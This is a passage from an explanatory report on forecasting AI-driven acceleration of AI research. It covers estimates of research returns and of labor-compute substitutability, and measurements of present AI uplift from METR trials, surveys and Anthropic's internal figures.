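Most of these figures are about training, but the feedback loop depends on how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can run. Tadepalli therefore prefers an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Raw prices for a fixed capability fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark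 and the score. Those declines partly reflect changes in pricing and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. A company whose chips are all busy would have to take chips away from other work to do that extra training.

Some of the measured progress may also come from larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in runs of $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times less in runs of $3 \times 10^{16}$. A company that had already adopted the transformer would therefore measure a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency when it trained with thirty times as much compute, even if it had discovered nothing else.

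Gundlach's group extrapolated these comparisons to the largest training runs and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. Tadepalli reports that changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year. If only these other changes contributed once compute stopped growing, r would be about 0.1.

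This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a new design that works well at large scale would bring its full gain as soon as somebody found it, even on a fixed stock of chips. The evidence is also thin. The experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, so the group had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behavior. Still, dividing the usual efficiency figures by headcount credits researchers with gains that may have come from bigger computers.

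Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The Epoch AI reviewer found this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models' designs are not that different. His best guess was still tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times a year, though he said this estimate might change from day to day.

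### How fast research input grows

The estimate of r depends on which researchers are counted, even though counting them seems easier than measuring efficiency. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and staff at the leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing his figure for efficiency growth by the companies' staff growth gives an r of about 1.1, while dividing it by the sector's gives more than 4.

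Neither count is obviously right, because the leading companies make many of the discoveries but also use work published by everyone else. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones in a new field, because they start from a lower base. The data could in principle show which measure predicts progress best, but the paper finds that often no measure does significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect at all.

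Headcount also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli cites a method that includes it by weighting each input by its share of research spending. If compute is two thirds of spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, total research input grows 3.2-fold. This lowers his estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.8.

Outsiders know little about these shares. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like AI companies to release, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. Inference, the compute used to run finished models, matters more as AI does more of the research, because the AI's work then counts as research input and belongs in the denominator of r. If AI assistance increases a company's research input by 50 percent in one year, on top of the growth in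 staff, input grows 3.5-fold instead of 2.4-fold, and Tadepalli's r drops from 1.07 to 0.73.

Purchased data raises the same problem. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. If such data drives much of the progress, the people who produce it are part of the research input, but the AI companies' headcounts leave them out.

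### Published values of r

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much playing strength each new version gains. Doubling computing time adds about 100 points to a program's chess rating, so Erdil and colleagues could convert gains in strength into gains in efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes that developers ran each day.

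In computer chess, efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to the same data, using 255 data points, and got 0.83, so the two methods put r on opposite sides of 1. Division works when both series grow steadily, or when input keeps rising and λ is large. Chess met neither condition, because efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network, and λ was only about 0.4.

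Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other fields. For computer vision, for example, they had one average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers. They started from a broad prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that one rate. Their estimates of r were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems.

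The SAT figure shows how rough the inputs can be. One paper stated in its abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and concluded that SAT algorithms had also doubled in efficiency every two years.

Eth and Davidson started mainly from the computer vision result. They thought r might be up to twice as high because improvements in training combine with later refinements, and perhaps twice as high again because measuring efficiency leaves out new capabilities. This gave a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because compute had been growing throughout the period they studied.

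| Source | Basis | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, equation fitted to 255 data points | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, one average growth rate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted by judgment | – | 1 to 4; 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
| Forethought | Earlier estimates, adjusted for limited compute and smarter AI | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
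| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency estimates divided by company staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models and the unadjusted range from Eth and Davidson include no values below 1. The language model estimate is based on efficiency growing threefold a year, a rate that Epoch AI's reviewer considers too low. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the estimate would roughly double.

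Several rows of the table use the same research, so the table contains less evidence than it appears to. Both Davidson papers draw heavily on the work of Erdil and his coauthors, and much of that evidence is about computer vision. If progress in recognizing images was unusually easy between 2012 and 2022, several of these estimates are too high for the same reason.

Erdil and colleagues' estimates for chess and computer vision also measure different things. The chess estimate is based on the efficiency of running Stockfish, which is the kind of efficiency the feedback loop requires, while the vision estimate is based on the efficiency of training. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because the data are better. But finding improvements to a chess program may not resemble finding improvements to a language model, so a forecaster has to choose between the better data and the field closer to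 language models.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The threshold at 1 applies once AI does all the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress could become self-sustaining while people still do some of the research. He argues that this requires two kinds of return: AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

Neither is enough without the other. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still require people hold everything up. If AI only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the number of AI researchers it can run does not grow. Tadepalli expresses the two returns as

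$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency on tasks that AI can do, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input, and $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The slower of the two processes eventually limits the rate of progress, so a software intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

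Tadepalli's value for efficiency is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. He gets 3.45 for capability by combining the distribution of task lengths with the growth of METR's time horizon, counting only the 46 percent of that growth that he attributes to software. With these values, doubling cumulative research input makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and reduces the human share of the work by a factor of 2.5.

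He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56 percent of the draws, capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. In 37 percent of the draws, only capability returns were above 1.

Tadepalli's 49 percent is the share of draws from distributions that he chose to cover the published estimates. He warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, and he thinks such noisy historical data can't support a precise probability. His figure for efficiency growth, for example, depends on weights that the data don't determine. It averages four estimates, with half the weight on the price data for running AI models and a sixth each on pretraining, computer vision and Gundlach's gains that don't depend on scale. Equal weights would have given efficiency returns of 0.92 instead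 of 1.07. Leaving out Gundlach's figure and keeping the other weights in proportion would have given about 1.26.

The result is hard to compare with other forecasts for two reasons. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person also counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives the last stage of the AI Futures Model.

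Cunningham and colleagues instead used data on how much AI helps researchers now. They calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated from reported gains among AI engineers that each point had raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but they also found signs that the effect was growing, and they call the calculation tentative.

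### Whether history can answer the question

A longer record might not help. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the Jones equation to US data on productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series rose so closely together that the 67 annual values were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent values would be. The data couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Dividing the growth rates still gives an r of about 0.27, but that estimate is meaningful only if you already believe that research drives productivity.

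The series for AI are much shorter, and they often cover different years. Tadepalli's price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, his staff data start in late 2022, and his other efficiency estimates mostly describe the decade before that. The formula for r assumes steady growth, but the companies' hiring sped up sharply after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Jones equation, faster hiring raises efficiency growth gradually, so dividing efficiency growth by the new hiring rate too soon underestimates r.

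Research input may also respond to progress. If people join a field because it is advancing quickly, progress and headcount rise together even when the new people contribute little. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changed the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in chess and didn't find one they trusted.

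Even perfect historical records would cover only human researchers whose computing power kept growing. Each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements available, such as methods that work only in large models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that with fixed hardware these improvements could run out, and ideas could get harder to find much faster than the historical data suggest. λ might also differ for AI researchers, because thousands of copies of the same model could duplicate each other's work more than thousands of people do, or coordinate better. Nobody has run a fully automated laboratory, so past data can't show which will happen.

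Forecasters therefore have to adjust the historical estimates by judgment, and a formal model can make the result look more solid than it is. Forethought's paper gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over research. Davidson and Houlden chose a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and spread the probability evenly on a log scale, which puts 58 percent of it above 1. Starting the range at 0.2 would have lowered that share to 44 percent, and no measurement rules out 0.2 while allowing 0.4.

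Davidson and Houlden write that guesswork and subjective judgment significantly influence their results, and that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They defend the model for its broader conclusion that AI could easily make more than three years of progress in one year, might make more than ten, and won't make thirty without a radically new approach.

The defense is stronger for three years of AI progress in one year than for ten. Davidson and Houlden expect automation to speed up software progress about eightfold at first. If that pace held steady, software would advance eight years in one, which they count as four years of overall AI progress because software has driven about half of it. So three years of overall progress in one doesn't require r to be above 1, as long as it isn't far below. Ten years of overall progress would require twenty years of software progress, which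 is possible in one year with an initial eightfold speed-up only if progress keeps accelerating.

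## Whether limited compute would hold automated research back

Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, which takes chips and time, and replacing the researchers with AI doesn't supply more of either. The eightfold speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's calculation already includes a guess about how much limited compute would slow research. Forethought based its range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up partly on surveys of AI researchers about how much a compute shortage would hold them back, and partly on a simple formula for combining labor with compute.

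Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 100 chips for a week. Each researcher can run one experiment a week. If the company adds a million automated researchers but no chips, each researcher can run only one experiment about every 19 years. The automated researchers also need chips to run on. And a three-week training run still takes three weeks, however many researchers there are.

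A sensible company would run only the most promising experiments and use the extra labor to choose them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers who thought AI could learn much more from the same compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping failing experiments early, testing ideas on smaller models, and working on improvements that need no large training run. The researchers still expected waiting times to limit progress. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster overall, and stressed how unsure they were.

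Past values of r can't show whether limited compute would hold automated research back, because experiment compute grew along with the number of researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion, but his model leaves out experiment compute, so his 49 percent does not account for that possibility.

### Substitutes and complements

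The dispute comes down to how well labor can stand in for compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which they usually put into the following formula:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is labor, all as multiples of today's level. The weight γ is compute's share of research spending today. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. Research effort then has no ceiling, but each addition of labor raises it by less.

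The table shows research effort when labor increases and compute stays fixed, with γ at two thirds.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.87 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 126 | No limit |

A hundredfold increase in labor thus raises research effort by half, or almost fivefold, or sixteenfold, depending on σ.

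Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when better software alone could produce explosive growth if the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ equals 1, only labor's part of the formula grows, so r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 with these weights. Both of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are well below 3. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could produce explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

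### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimizes its costs responds by buying more compute per researcher, and the size of the response gives σ:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

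Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute falls by a factor of ten relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company buys about three times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its spending falls. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much per researcher, and that share stays the same. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much.

The data required a lot of guesswork. The headcounts cover all staff, including people who do no research. Wages came from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but many of the others came from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute using rental prices for the chips that each company was probably using. They had almost no data on research compute. A news report had put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute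 in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The final dataset has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind.

They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for their doubts about the data. If this estimate is right, labor substitutes for compute very well.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. They reasoned that as those models grow, useful experiments probably have to grow too. The number of frontier experiments is

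$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where x is how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller runs. If they can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is compatible with zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

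An invented example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages and headcount stay the same, and the company's research compute and its largest training run both grow a thousandfold. Compute per researcher has risen a thousandfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, which gives a σ of 3. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs a hundred times as much, and the company runs the same number of them per researcher. It didn't replace any of these experiments with labor, even though labor became a hundred times cheaper relative to them, which gives a σ of 0.

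Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other choices of data and method:

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Correction using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

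They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the last row is an exception. With compute prices calculated differently, the raw-compute estimate falls about one standard error below the threshold of 1. The evidence that labor and compute are substitutes therefore depends both on how one prices compute and on ignoring the growth of frontier models.

### Why the data cannot choose

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ. Adding it changed σ drastically, which counts against the raw-compute version. In an earlier draft, they said they would pick the frontier version if they had to choose. But they noted that if both versions are wrong, adding training-run size could have made the estimate worse.

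The frontier version has its own serious problem, which is that the number of frontier experiments in the data never changes, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute everywhere. So the regression can only measure how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed a lot.

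The ratio of experiment compute to training compute may well have changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may not count the same things. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would be harmless because it would change only the regression's constant. But if the ratio rose from one to three in the early years to nine to one in 2024, the number of frontier experiments grew 27-fold while the regression treated it as fixed.

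Even perfect accounts from the four companies might not show why they bought more compute, because compute got cheaper and frontier models got larger in the same years. The companies could have bought more because prices fell or because larger models required larger experiments. Data from a company that kept its models the same size while compute prices fell would help separate the two explanations.

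The method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of labor and compute. One reader of the study doubted this, guessing that Anthropic would get 50 percent more output from twice as many researchers but only 18 percent more from twice as many chips, although it spends over three times as much on chips as on researchers. If σ were 1 and the company were minimizing its costs, its spending on each would be proportional to those gains. By the reader's numbers, the actual split was off by a factor of nine. These numbers are only guesses, but if a company can't hire good researchers as fast as it would like, we can learn little about σ from its purchases.

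Another reader made the more basic objection that better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments. Labor and experiments then grow together, so neither becomes scarce, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion even if σ is low. One of the study's two authors agreed, provided that the same advances make both researchers and experiments more efficient.

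However, more efficient algorithms don't help in the frontier version, because they also make the frontier model more capable, and an experiment at that level still takes the same fraction of the company's chips. The company could avoid this by not advancing its frontier for a while and running experiments below it that use less compute. Whether it would learn enough from them again depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

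### What modelers assume

People who build timeline models have to choose a σ anyway. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE both treat experiment compute as an input to AI research, along with the compute that runs automated workers. Davidson's model uses functions with constant elasticity of substitution for software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*).

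The AI Futures Model treats coding labor and experiment compute as slight complements, with a median elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87. It also discounts parallel work before combining it with compute, so a hundred times as many programmers count as only about ten times as many. The AI Futures Project's 90 percent interval for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. Even the low end wouldn't stop progress in the model, because research taste doesn't count as coding labor and can keep improving. A forecaster can therefore believe that coding labor has a tight limit on how much it speeds up research and still expect an intelligence explosion.

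Kwa sets σ to exactly 1 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Most of his simplifications make the forecast later, but he notes that this one makes it earlier. When he asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model didn't do the same, Lifland said that with a σ of 1, unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with constant labor, which seemed implausible. Kwa found it less implausible. He thought that with infinite compute, developers would reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and might then take only months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with current compute.

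He also argues, more practically, that the choice hardly matters for the 10- to 100-fold change he expects in the ratio of effective labor to compute. The earlier table mostly supports him against the AI Futures Project. With ten times the labor, a σ of 0.87 gives 2.0 times the research effort and a σ of 1 gives 2.2. With a hundred times the labor, the figures are 3.4 and 4.6, a gap that is noticeable but small compared with the model's other uncertainties.

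The defense fails if σ is much lower. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labor gives only 1.5 times the research effort, a third of what Kwa's assumption implies, and Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate of σ is even lower. The choice of σ also matters more when automation comes early. In Kwa's runs that reach 99 percent automation around 2034, the ratio of compute to labor barely changes. In the fastest runs, automation outpaces the supply of chips, and each human or AI coder has much less compute than today. Compute per coder falls even further in a software intelligence explosion, which happens with no new chips.

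### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that more theory and more analysis of old data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments. They suggested giving groups of researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. If γ is two thirds, a group with a tenth of the usual compute should make 14 percent of the usual progress if σ is 0.5, 22 percent if it is 1, and 30 percent if it is 2. Because the budgets are random, the results would not be biased by companies' tendency to buy more compute when they expect it to pay off.

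Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. The result would bear directly on the choice between raw compute and frontier experiments, because if small runs reliably predict large ones, a fixed stock of chips allows many useful experiments. They acknowledged that only a few companies could test this at the frontier, since it takes a frontier-sized training run.

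Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. Some teams could get ten times the usual staff, some ten times the compute, and some both. The teams with more of both would show how much large efforts gain or lose from their size, and the teams with more of only one would show how well labor and compute can replace each other. The researchers note that this would be expensive.

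A cheaper version uses AI agents as the extra labor. A company could give a thousand agents the same total compute budget as ten, which it could never afford to do with people. Agents are also the kind of labor the forecast is about. But if a thousand agents achieve little more than ten, the cause could be either a lack of compute or agents all having the same ideas. To tell which, the company would have to give some groups of agents more compute and see whether they achieve more than the others.

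The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Unfortunately, doubling an input is too small a change to reveal much:

| σ | Gain from twice the researchers | Gain from twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 30% | 63% |

A manager would have to distinguish a 20 percent gain from a 26 percent one, for a change he or she may never have seen. The weight γ is also uncertain. If it were 0.59 instead of 0.67, a σ of 0.5 would also give a 26 percent gain from doubling the number of researchers, so the answer about researchers alone could not identify σ. Asking about a tenfold or hundredfold change would separate the values of σ much better, but managers have even less experience of changes that large.

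No results from such experiments seem to have come out by late 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for both the randomized experiments and the survey, and they listed field experiments inside the companies as future work. The only estimate of substitutability they cited was Whitfill and Wu's, which they called inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomized trials, and both are coauthors of the 2026 paper, so they would probably have mentioned a result, though a company could have run a trial and kept it private.

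### A thousand times more labor per chip

Even a well-run experiment would measure σ only near the ratio of labor to compute that it tested. The formula assumes that σ is the same at every ratio, mainly to keep the mathematics simple. The first extra researchers might save a lot of compute by removing bugs and stopping bad runs early, but later ones would have fewer such savings left to find. An experiment with ten times the labor could therefore find a σ above 1, while at a thousand times the labor every experiment would already be well designed and further progress would require running more of them.

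The estimates from 2014 to 2024 could also overstate how much limited compute would hold research back. AI might eventually think fifty times faster than people and predict the outcome of an experiment much better than anyone does today, and companies can't hire people who do either. Because the estimates treat all labor as the same, they can't show whether faster or better thinking replaces compute where adding more people does not.

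Researchers could test extreme ratios of labor to compute cheaply by cutting compute instead of adding labor. A team with a thousandth of its usual compute has a thousand times as much labor per chip. Under the formula, it would make 0.15 percent of its usual progress if σ is 0.5, 1 percent if σ is 1, and almost 13 percent if σ is 2. These differences would be easy to detect. But the team would work on tiny models, and its discoveries might not carry over to large ones.

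One defender of a fast takeoff finds low values of σ suspicious for another reason. If σ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort by only half, while a thousandfold cut would reduce it more than 300-fold. The defender argues that it would be a strange coincidence if AI companies had grown to just the size at which extra labor stops helping. This is less strange if companies choose their ratio of labor to compute, since a company that is short of chips buys chips before it hires more people. Companies would then stay near the balanced ratio as they grew, and their records would contain little evidence about other ratios.

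Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, since it depends on how AI differs from human researchers and on how much extra intelligence helps. They suggest measuring how much research effort increases with each gain in AI capability, and repeating the measurement as AI improves. If compute became a bottleneck, the increase would shrink with each new generation of models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the companies' records may already cover a wide range of ratios.

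## How much AI speeds up AI research now

Timeline models also need an estimate of how much research labor AI supplies today. Forecasters express this as uplift, and some would rather base a model on it than on time horizons, because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder implies. Published estimates of the time horizon an Automated Coder requires range from about a month to more than a century. For coding uplift, Kokotajlo requires 20x, and the full AI Futures Model gives 32x in its median case.

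The AI Futures Project's simplest uplift model has three inputs: today's coding uplift, the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and a doubling time. The doubling time applies to the gain, meaning uplift minus 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for present uplift and five months for the doubling time. To reach an uplift of 20x, the gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Requiring 32x instead adds less than four months. But Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift is 1.04x, and starting from there adds almost two years. Present uplift is now the hardest question, but researchers can at least study it.

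### From one task to the pace of research

AI can speed up a single task, all of a person's coding, or research as a whole, and these three speedups can differ widely. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of her time coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70, so her overall speedup is 1.43x. Even if the coding took no time, her overall speedup would be only 1.67x. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this limit because people can't review code as fast as AI now writes it.

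If AI does a share f of the work in negligible time and people do the rest, then

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

This is the uplift to labor. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs compute and because extra labor has diminishing returns. To estimate the overall speedup, Kwa raises the labor uplift to a power that he puts between roughly 0.1 and 0.3.

| Share automated (f) | Labor uplift | Research pace, power of 0.1 | Research pace, power of 0.3 |
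|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 1.03x | 1.09x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.07x | 1.23x |
| 75% | 4x | 1.15x | 1.52x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.26x | 2.0x |
| 99% | 100x | 1.6x | 4.0x |

The formula assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks, and that checking AI's work takes no time. It is also very sensitive to the last few tasks. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation doubles the uplift, while going from 25 to 26 percent barely changes it.

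### Randomized trials

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure uplift on a task. In early 2025, METR ran one in which 16 software developers did 246 tasks from projects they already worked on (Fortune, 2025). METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), an uplift of 0.84x. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated the time it saved by 40 percentage points on average.

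That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 to update it, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent (an uplift of 1.22x) for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4 percent (1.04x) for the 47 new ones. The intervals around both estimates include the possibility of no effect.

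METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. If such tasks made up a fifth of a developer's work and AI saved 18 percent of the time on the rest, the true speedup would be 1.48x, but METR would measure 1.22x.

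Timing was also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and couldn't say how long the first task had taken. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure work on open-source software, which is only part of what AI researchers do.

### What technical workers report

Surveys can cover a person's whole job. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and startup founders. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR worded the question about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4x and 2x.

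The answers differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. But she would never have spent a week on a dashboard, and having one may add little to her project. A forecaster should use the value figure, since timeline models depend on how much more research gets done.

Respondents also estimated that the value uplift had been 1.3x in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial found a slowdown. The trial covered different people and different work, so both results could be right, but the comparison gives little reason to trust the size of the survey's estimates. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public output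 of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures are higher. In a poll of 130 Anthropic employees about Claude Mythos Preview, typical estimates of the productivity gain were about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that nobody knows what the respondents meant. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. The essay's title continues "I would radically shorten my timelines", so its author evidently doubts the literal reading. Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each, so the trend across its surveys is also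 unreliable.

Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and acknowledges that this overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) used the company's code output to estimate how much AI raises its researchers' productivity. It got more than 2x under several assumptions, including 2.33x to 2.66x if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. But it warned that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. AI could also be producing a large amount of code that is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as the code people used to write.

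METR's figure is for researchers' labor, while Anthropic put the uplift from Mythos to research and development as a whole at "well short of" 2x. The two figures are compatible. If research speed is proportional to labor raised to the power of 0.3, even a 4x labor uplift speeds up research only 1.5-fold.

METR's later assessment at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the surveys. It found that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone had increased the pace by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace scales with labor uplift to the power of 0.3, that requires an uplift of nearly 6x, and lower powers require far more. Either labor matters more than Kwa assumes, or METR's estimate is too high.

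Anthropic has also tried to measure the automated share directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which rates work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the fourth level AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the sixth it works with no human involvement. Anthropic rated its own work using records such as Slack messages. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work reached the sixth level.

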